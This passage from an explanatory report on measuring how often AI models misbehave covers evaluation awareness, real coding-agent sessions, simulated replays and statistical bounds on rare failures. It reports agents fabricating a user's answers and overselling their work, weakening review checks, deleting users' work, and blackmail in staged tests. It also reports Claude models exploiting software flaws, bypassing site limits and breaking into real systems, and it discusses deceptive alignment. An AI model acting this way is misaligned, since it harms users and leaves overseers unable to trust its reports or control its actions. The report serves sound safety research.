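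The rise in blackmail from 0 to 13 runs could have a similar explanation. Removing the patterns may have made the model less likely to avoid harmful behavior, as well as less likely to identify the scenario as a test. Researchers could test this by removing other patterns of similar strength as a control, and by checking whether removing the original patterns makes the model behave worse in situations it already treats as real.

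Researchers can check such methods on a model whose behavior in real use they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model that learned to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code during tests but not in deployment. Adjusting its internal activity made it write code during a test as it would in deployment. This shows that the method can work, but models that learn during ordinary training to recognize tests may represent being tested differently.

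It would also help to detect when a model suspects a test but doesn't say so. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it thought it was in a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They tried three kinds of tools that read a model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

Their trained model is better suited to studying how models recognize exams than how they recognize high-stakes tests such as a staged shutdown. It used its symbol in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 0.2% of those in the agentic misalignment scenarios. The original Qwen model had mentioned being in an evaluation in 13.5% of its runs on those scenarios. When the researchers told the trained model that it was being evaluated, it still used the symbol in only 0.4% of these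 runs.

A test can still be useful if a model is suspicious of it, as long as the same suspicion would arise in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes awareness caused by the task itself from awareness caused by other features of a scenario. If an unusual ethical request makes a model suspect a test, the same request from a real user probably will too. Fake email addresses or suspiciously neat files are a bigger problem, because real work is less likely to contain them.

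Developers can remove some of these clues by building tests from real work. In an experiment with records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions, Williams and colleagues used a model to imitate the software tools an AI agent would call. They showed a second model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session. At first, the second model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a matching copy of the code, records of past tool calls and read-only access to online services.

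## How often agents misbehave in real work

Most of the rates given so far come from chat, in which a model reads a message and writes a reply. An AI agent may take dozens of actions between user messages. It reads files, runs commands, installs software, and tries something else when a command fails. *SWE-chat* (2026), by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, describes a public collection of sessions in which programmers worked with such agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), by Tang, Chen and colleagues, reports that the collection covers 6,000 sessions and more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 60 calls per session.

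Misbehavior rates measured in chat may not apply to agents. An agent has more chances to go wrong in each task, and it more often runs into obstacles, such as a failing test or a missing password, that make cutting corners the easiest way to finish. Its mistakes can also do damage before anyone reads its output, because it may run a bad command that a chatbot would only suggest to the user.

### How small risks add up over a long task

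The formula used earlier for turns, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that an agent misbehaves at least once in n steps, if each step carries an independent chance p. Agents take far more steps, so small chances add up:

| Chance per step | 10 steps | 60 steps | 300 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% | 63% |

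As agents take on longer jobs, the share of jobs with misbehavior can rise even if the rate per step falls. For example, an agent that halves its rate per step but takes five times as many steps per job will misbehave in more of its jobs.

The independence assumption is doubtful here. An exact version of the formula replaces p with hᵢ, the chance that the first failure comes at step i, given that nothing has gone wrong before:

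chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

For routine steps such as opening a file, h is probably close to zero, but it may jump when a tool breaks. If it does, the number of obstacles an agent meets matters more than the number of steps it takes.

Failures can also come in runs. Suppose agents take 300,000 steps across 1,000 sessions and misbehave in 30 of those steps. If the bad steps are scattered, they affect about 30 sessions, or 3%. If they come in runs of ten, because the agent keeps building on one false claim, they affect three sessions, or 0.3%.

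Tang and colleagues found that problems cluster across sessions too. After a session in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, the chance of another in the same project was 51.9%, compared with 33.6% after a session without objections. This may be because some projects are harder and some developers complain more readily, rather than because one problem causes the next. Either way, an average rate will be too low for some projects and too high for others.

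### False claims of success in 8,600 coding sessions

Researchers graded 8,600 coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from their own organization's use of coding agents, for two kinds of misbehavior. One was overselling, or giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports. The Redwood Research complaint about Claude, described earlier, inspired this category. The other was weakening the checks on the agent's own work without the user's permission, for example by skipping a required review. The researchers found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe weakening of checks in 1.9%.

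In one severe case of overselling, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but a broken tool returned blank answers to all sixteen of its questions. The agent made up answers, recorded them as the user's decisions, and saved the record for other agents to follow. The user then asked where the answers had come from. In a milder case, an agent listed a link on a web page as "verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page.

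A case counted as severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. Honest incompetence didn't count as severe, so misreading a test result was treated differently from inventing one. A false claim still counted if the agent later apologized for it.

Claude Opus 5 graded the sessions using written instructions. Another Claude model had drafted these from a description of each behavior and some annotated examples, and the researchers rewrote them by hand where necessary. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, read cases marked severe, compared the results with a small set they had labeled themselves, and revised the instructions. After several rounds of this, they had GPT-5.6 Sol review every severe verdict. It made the best case that the agent had not misbehaved, then decided whether the verdict should stand.

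These checks mainly catch false alarms and do less to find cases the grader missed. The researchers say misleading omissions were hard to spot because the grader had to check the entire transcript. They also called a case severe only when the transcript alone could prove it. The true rate of severe overselling in these sessions could therefore be well above 1.8%.

The 1.9% figure for weakened review is harder to generalize. In 6,000 sessions, it amounts to about 114 cases. One user supplied almost half of the severe cases, which would be around 50, possibly because that user's projects had detailed review rules for agents to break. Many other sessions involved no review, so the rate among sessions that did must have been higher than 1.9%, but the overall figure doesn't show how much higher.

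The developers in SWE-chat had also chosen to make their sessions public, so the rates may not apply to private company projects. The rates also mostly describe Claude, because Tang and colleagues report that Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses labeled with a model name.

### What developers object to

Most coding sessions go reasonably well. In *SWE-chat*, a model gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of 50 or more. But a successful session can still contain a false claim or an unwanted change, and developers often notice these.

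Tang and colleagues combined SWE-chat with a larger set of public coding logs, 20,574 sessions in total. They counted a problem only if the developer objected to it. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for such problems, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and gave an inaccurate report of their own work in 23%. There were about 18 inaccurate reports per 100 sessions, ten times the rate of severe overselling. This count includes minor errors and honest mistakes, sometimes several from one session, but it excludes any false claim that the developer believed.

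Lasting damage was rare. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Eleven episodes, about one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent deleting unsaved work and rewriting the project's history. But the grader matched the experts' severity ratings only 64% of the time, so the true number could be quite different.

The low number also depends on people watching the agents. In cases where the log showed how a problem was resolved, the agent fixed it after the developer objected 91% of the time and corrected itself only 3% of the time. Developers tend to delegate larger tasks to command-line agents than to agents built into a code editor. Of the damage command-line agents did, 7.8% affected external systems, compared with 1.6% for agents in editors.

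Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell, while violated instructions and inaccurate reports became a larger share of the problems. Better models may explain the fall, but the average would have fallen anyway because developers moved toward command-line agents, which had about 0.05 problems per message, compared with 0.13 in editors.

*Wink* (2026) describes an automated detector that doesn't rely on developers' objections. It checked about 42,800 coding-agent sessions from production traffic over five weeks and flagged 29.2%. Agents failed to follow instructions in 16.0% of sessions, had tool calls fail in 14.0%, made changes nobody had requested in 6.6%, and got stuck in loops in 5.2%. Much of this is unreliability rather than misalignment, since an agent stuck in a loop, for example, wastes time without misleading anyone.

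### Replaying coding work with simulated tools

OpenAI has also used deployment simulation on its employees' sessions with Codex, its coding agent. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 of these sessions, chosen at random from those for which they had a complete copy of the code.

Because an unreleased model can't safely act on real systems, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play the part of the tools. The model under test issues a command, and the simulator writes a response. Four resources make the responses more realistic:

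- The simulator sees the original session. It can return the same result for the same command and adapt it for a similar one. This also reproduces lost connections and other failures that can set off misbehavior.
- It has a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. It can run many commands there and return the actual results.
- It can search a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions to see what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
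- It has read-only access to online services, so it can find out what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

With these resources, the simulated sessions fooled a judge 49.5% of the time instead of 11.6%. Williams and colleagues had spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator and the judge, so the result isn't explained by an unrefined judge. Still, the judge was GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might detect differences that it missed. The original session also helps least when the new model acts very differently from the old one, and some new kinds of misbehavior may appear in those cases.

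A more direct check was to have GPT-5.4 replay its own sessions. It misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real work.

OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-5.5. It had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue the same internal coding sessions, and its monitor for coding agents rated the final turn of each from 0 to 4. Both models received a 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither received a 4. If the sample was about as large as the one Williams and colleagues describe, 0.01% is only about 12 cases per model, too few to detect a modest difference in serious misbehavior.

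GPT-5.5 showed slightly more low-severity misbehavior than GPT-5.4. It was more likely to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on what code it could change, and act when the user had only asked a question. Developers complained about similar behavior in the public logs. OpenAI later reported serious misbehavior by GPT-6 Astra in 0.063% of simulated internal tasks. That is about six times the earlier figure, but it counts tasks instead of final turns and comes from a different sample.

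### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes things Claude did on real computer systems. The cases fall into four groups:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
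- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

These examples show that Claude can take such actions outside a simulation, but not how often it does. Calculating a rate would require a systematic count of cases and the number of sessions in which Claude had web access and could have done the same thing. The examples also mix evaluations with internal use and don't cover customers' use.

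For one set of more serious incidents, the totals needed to calculate a rate are available. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. They also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of released models. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was really online and was willing to take harmful actions to complete its task.

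In July, a review of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs found three such incidents, involving six runs (about four in 100,000), according to TechSpot. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

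Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2,500 times the rate of four in 481 million. The second rate is lower because that search included a huge number of transcripts in which Claude had little or no opportunity to break into a real system, not because the models had become safer. To estimate how Claude behaves when it has such an opportunity, the best denominator would be the number of tests in which it was connected to the internet after being told that it wasn't. That number is probably far smaller than 141,006, and the resulting rate would still describe hacking exercises rather than ordinary work.

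### Why the published rates are so far apart

The lowest rates come from Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, another of its models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's safety document, reports that the model was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002% of completions and circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01%. A completion is a single model output, and an agent produces many in a session.

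| Source of the rate | What counted | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded SWE-chat sessions | Severe overselling | Session | 1.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate reports that a developer objected to | Session | About 18 per 100 |
| *Wink* | Changes nobody requested | Session | 6.6% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 replay | Misalignment rated 3 out of 4 | Final turn | 0.01% |
| *Reckless Agentic Behavior* | Clearly dishonest behavior | Completion | Below 0.0002% |

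The units explain only part of the spread. If every tool call in SWE-chat came from a separate completion, an average session would contain about 60 completions. Under the independence assumption, a rate of 0.0002% per completion would then be about 0.012% per session, still 150 times lower than the 1.8% for severe overselling. The models, tasks and grading standards also differ. An agent that says "all tests pass" without running them has oversold its work, but a monitor looking for clear dishonesty might not flag it. Running both graders on the same sessions would show how much of the difference comes from the standards.

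A rough comparison suggests that agents misreport their work more often than chatbots do. Based on figures from Tang and colleagues, developers objected to an inaccurate report about 1.4 times per 100 messages on the command line and 2.7 times in editors. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work in 0.26% of turns. However, coding agents have more opportunities to misreport because they constantly report finished work. Developers can also run the code and find that a report was wrong, and their objections cover honest mistakes as well as fabrications.

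### Comparing real work with tests of agents

Unrequested changes are one of the behaviors that can be compared most directly between tests and real use. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their task while appearing to complete it. Agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases in its file-management tasks. The detector in *Wink* found unrequested changes in 6.6% of real sessions, about a third of the highest test rate.

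That factor of three is far smaller than the ratios of 61 to 1,230 for disallowed content in ChatGPT. One reason is that almost every coding session gives an agent files to change, so agents often have the chance to fail this way. But the factor is only a rough guide, because 21.5% is the highest rate in the test and the agents, tasks and definitions differ.

The rates of false reports in testing and real work are close only by coincidence, because they measure different things. GPT-5's reasoning model was deceptive in 17% of OpenAI's impossible coding tasks. In real work, developers objected to about 18 inaccurate reports per 100 sessions, but that figure includes honest mistakes as well as deception, and most of the tasks were possible.

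Tests of destructive actions are even harder to match with real use. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 out of 1 on OpenAI's test of avoiding accidental destruction, up from 0.86 for GPT-5.4. On a harder test, the models had to undo their own changes after a long session without touching the user's, and the score for preserving the user's work rose from 0.53 to 0.57. Yet in the replayed sessions, GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to act as though existing work was its own. These behaviors are related but different, so GPT-5.5 may have become better at undoing changes but worse at recognizing whose work it was dealing with in other situations.

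Claude Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of cases in a test with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The testers had written the beginning of the model's output, which real users normally don't do. The monitoring rates in *Reckless Agentic Behavior* cover different behavior, so their ratio to the test rates wouldn't measure the gap between tests and real use.

There is no fair way to compare staged tests of blackmail or covert sabotage with ordinary use. The public coding logs consist mostly of developers asking for features and repairs, and they don't show how often an agent learns that someone plans to replace it or retrain another model. A fair comparison would need a count of those situations and a record of what the agent did in each.

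## What a low rate can and cannot rule out

If a kind of misbehavior never turns up in a sample of ordinary use, the model may never do it, or may do it too rarely for the sample to include a case. The larger the sample, the lower the upper limit we can put on how common the misbehavior could be.

### When a sample contains no cases

If a model misbehaves in a share p of its turns, the chance that N randomly chosen turns include no misbehavior is (1 − p)ᴺ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the one that makes this chance 5%:

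(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

If N samples contain no cases of misbehavior, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty sets of N samples would contain no cases.

For 700,000 turns, the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sample, the upper bound is about 0.0004%, or one turn in 233,000. At a billion turns a day, that still allows about 4,300 cases a day. The true number could be zero, but the sample can't show that. To bring the bound down to one case a day, a developer would need to check three billion turns and find no cases.

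The rule assumes that the grader detects every case. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to about 8,600 cases a day. A grader that raises false alarms will rarely report zero cases, even if the model never misbehaves.

### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of misbehavior

The rule of three works when someone knows what to look for. Finding a kind of misbehavior that nobody has defined takes more than one case, so Williams and colleagues set a higher threshold for their audit of GPT-5.4's traffic. They predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur as often as once in 35,000 turns (0.00286%).

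Besides assuming that the audit would notice anything with ten cases in the sample, they allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing any that reached the threshold. Dividing the 5% among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each, so the threshold is the rate at which:

P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 turns) = 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

This is true when the expected number of cases is about 20, and 20 / 700,000 is 0.00286%. The need for ten cases accounts for most of the difference from the rule of three:

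| Requirement | Expected cases needed | Rate in 700,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| At least one case of one kind | 3.0 | 0.0004% |
| At least ten cases of one kind | 15.7 | 0.0022% |
| At least ten cases of each of ten kinds | 20.0 | 0.0029% |

The limit of ten new kinds hardly affects the result, since allowing for a hundred would raise the threshold only to about 0.0034%. The assumption that the audit never misses ten cases matters much more, because ten odd replies among 700,000 could easily pass for honest mistakes. If the audit needed 50 cases to detect a pattern, the threshold would be about 0.01%.

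The audit found no new misbehavior in GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that the model had no undiscovered misbehavior as common as calculator hacking, at 35 per 100,000 turns, but weak evidence about anything as rare as GPT-5.2's extremist content, at 0.9 per 100,000. A new behavior at that rate would appear about six times in the sample, too few for the audit to detect even under its own assumptions.

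### Rare failures that do most of the harm

Whether a few thousand cases a day is acceptable depends on what happens in each one. This invented example compares two failures over a billion turns:

| Failure | Rate | Cases | Work lost per case | Total work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | 0.3% | 3,000,000 | 1 hour | 3 million hours |
| Destroying a company's records | 0.00001% | 100 | 100,000 hours | 10 million hours |

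Destroying records is 30,000 times rarer than making false claims but causes more than three quarters of the harm. A sample of 700,000 turns would include about 2,100 false claims and have a 93% chance of including no destroyed records. After seeing none, the developer could say only that the rate of destroyed records was probably below 0.0004%. At that rate, the losses from destroyed records would be about 430 million hours.

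The result depends on the figure of 100,000 hours per case, which nobody can measure from traffic. At 1,000 hours, the rare failure would hardly matter, and a large enough figure would make any rare failure dominate the total. This is a good reason to distrust precise totals of expected harm. But counting all failures equally also involves a judgment about severity, since it treats a destroyed archive as no worse than a wasted hour.

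In practice, developers respond to severe incidents even when they are rare. The incidents in which Claude broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests were a tiny share of Anthropic's test runs, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes to the company's practices and a planned independent review with METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

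### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

An upper bound can be far above the true rate, and measuring a very low rate directly takes a very large sample. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 10 million samples.

A technique called importance sampling can need far fewer. The tester deliberately picks contexts where failures are likely, as a red-teamer would, then weights each result by how common its context is in real use. In the notation used earlier, with Q(c) as the share of tests that use context c:

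rate = Σ P(c) × m(c) = Σ Q(c) × [P(c) / Q(c)] × m(c)

The ratio P(c) / Q(c) corrects for the tester's choice of contexts. In the earlier worked example, hostile prompts made up 0.1% of traffic and the model failed on 20% of them, while it failed on 0.01% of ordinary prompts. A tester with 10,000 prompts could make half of them hostile:

| Context | Prompts | Expected failures | Weight, P(c) / Q(c) | Weighted failures |
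|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 5,000 | 0.5 | about 2 | about 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000.5 | | about 3 |

The search produces plenty of failures to study, with a raw failure rate of 10%. Weighting those failures to reflect real traffic gives an estimate of about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%, which is the true deployment rate.

In the example, the tester has a 61% chance of seeing no failures on ordinary prompts, which would make the estimate only 0.02%. The estimate also misses any failures in contexts the search skips entirely, and weighting can't correct for them.

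Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that any red-teaming method can become an estimator in this way, as long as the tester can calculate the weights. They tried it on three very small language models, estimating how often each would produce a particular word or fragment after random text. The true probabilities, which they established with about 4.3 billion runs, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs, and importance sampling gave the best estimates. But producing a single word is much simpler than the behavior developers worry about, which may take an agent many steps.

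Targeted sampling eliminates the most runs when failures cluster. Kim and colleagues tested models on math word problems whose names and numbers could be changed. On one problem, 82% of the mistakes by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, occurred when a particular fraction was set to 2/7. By learning to sample such cases more often, the researchers cut the number of runs they needed by a factor of up to 156. Clusters would be harder to find in real conversations, which have no ready list of numbers to vary.

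These experiments look for rare inputs, but a model can also give a rare bad reply to a common input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 openly harmful requests without any tricks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most likely reply to each. When 10,000 replies to each request were sampled at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

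To estimate such chances, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity. They sample replies from this version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method estimates m(c) for a given request, so a developer would still need P(c), the request's share of traffic, to calculate a deployment rate. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude.

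### When the search finds nothing

A search for very rare failures may find none even when they exist. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so returns an estimate of exactly zero. A developer could mistake that estimate for proof of safety.

Wu and Hilton also tried estimating the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. They recorded the model's internal activity on random inputs, fitted a statistical distribution to it, and calculated how often that distribution would produce the output. This was less accurate than importance sampling in their tests, but it could work where a search is hopeless. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns any input into a scrambled code. Finding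 an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

Parulekar and Liu developed another method that works on internal activity. They found that the best method depends on how heavily each type of error is penalized. Theirs often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tends to overestimate. For a catastrophic failure, a developer might reasonably prefer an estimate that errs on the high side.

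Even an accurate probability may not apply to real users. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long replies, which waste computing power. The method starts with random prompts, keeps the ones that get the longest replies, and generates similar prompts from them. It repeats this in stages and multiplies the shares of prompts that pass each stage. If 10% pass each of the first three stages and 30% pass the last, the estimated probability that a random prompt gets an extremely long reply is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%.

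The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 prompts. But the prompts are strings of word fragments drawn from a mathematical distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities aren't estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

Developers can best combine the two kinds of evidence because they have both the model and the traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest that future deployment simulations could oversample conversations where misbehavior is more likely, then correct for the oversampling. For example, a developer could replay every recorded session in which a tool broke and only a small share of the rest.

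### Forecasting from the most failure-prone queries

Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast how a model will respond to the most dangerous query in a much larger set. They start from each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a reply shows the misbehavior. A larger set of queries will usually include one with a higher p than any in the test. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, to estimate how quickly the highest p should rise as the set grows.

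1. They estimate p for every query in the test and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Near the top of the range, the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries scoring above ψ, falls along a roughly straight line: log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores.
3. The top score among n queries should be close to the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.
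4. They convert this score back into a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

As an invented example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01%. Extending the line gives:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
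| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |

A developer who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no misbehavior. According to the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries would probably include one that elicits misbehavior about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that a version of Claude wrote to get instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

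In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. A smaller experiment counted any reply that contained a key term, and its forecasts were also fairly accurate.

Another experiment is closer to ordinary use. Claude wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers forecast how likely a model would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under the set most likely to produce one. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, or 14 when no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely choice. What a model chooses on such a question may differ from what it would do with real tools.

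A large deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues forecast at most about three orders of magnitude beyond their tests. Going from 700,000 turns to a billion is a factor of 1,400, slightly outside that range, and going to a year of traffic at a billion turns a day is a factor of about 520,000. They also assumed that the test queries and the later ones came from the same mix, which may not hold for real users and attackers.

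### Why a past rate may not last

A misbehavior rate measured in March reflects the users, tools and attacks of that month. Williams and colleagues list several things that could change the mix of conversations, including new applications, world events, connections to other companies' software and seasonal habits. Grok's surge of sexualized images began soon after X added a photo-editing feature, and a sample of Grok's earlier posts would have given little warning of it.

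Small changes in wording can also greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used another model to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had less than a one in a million chance of answering harmfully, but for one rewording the chance was 19%. If everyone who asked the original question switched to that rewording, the failure rate would rise about 200,000-fold without any change in the model.

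Ordinary users might stumble on a wording that makes a model misbehave, but attackers look for one and can share what they find. A successful attack can therefore go from almost unknown to common in a few days, and a developer who knows about it may still not know how many people will use it next month.

New tools give models opportunities to misbehave that didn't exist in earlier traffic. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and removed its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic attributes this incident and its own earlier ones partly to the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, both of which it had described in earlier safety documents. These tendencies became far more dangerous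 once a model could reach real systems, and no one could have observed that change in years of conversations without internet access.

A low rate of misbehavior in ordinary chat could rise when the same model gets an unfamiliar job, because safety training may not carry over to new situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often affected only a narrow range of situations. If so, the low rate partly reflects how closely ordinary chat resembles the training.

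There is also evidence that training can work beyond the cases it was developed on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in long automated audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are encouraging for failures researchers can already measure, but they don't show that the same training would prevent a failure nobody has defined, or one that depends on a tool the model has never had.

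The measured rate can also become less accurate if graders see less of the models' reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Misbehavior that appears only under rare conditions

A model might misbehave only when a rare condition holds, such as having control of its own training files while nobody is checking its work. Ordinary traffic would almost never include that condition, so the measured rate would be close to zero no matter how the model would behave under it. Wu and Hilton discuss a particularly difficult case called deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is still in training and behaves well only while it is.

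Broad traffic still rules out many hypotheses of this kind. If a condition holds in a share s of turns and causes misbehavior with probability m, it adds s × m to the overall rate. When N turns contain no cases, the rule of three gives:

m < 3 / (N × s)

With a sample of 700,000 turns, a condition that holds in one turn in 1,000 could cause misbehavior in at most about 0.4% of the turns where it holds. A condition that holds in one turn in 100,000 could cause it in up to 43% of those turns, and one rarer than about one turn in 233,000 could cause it every time. These limits also assume that the grader would recognize the misbehavior.

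A low rate of misbehavior in real traffic is especially good evidence against the simplest form of deceptive alignment, in which a model misbehaves as soon as it recognizes that it is in real use. Ordinary conversations would trigger that behavior, so the failures would show up quickly. A model that misbehaves only when it also has valuable access and little supervision would be much harder to rule out. A developer would need to record how often agents work under those conditions and check far more of those sessions than a random sample would include.
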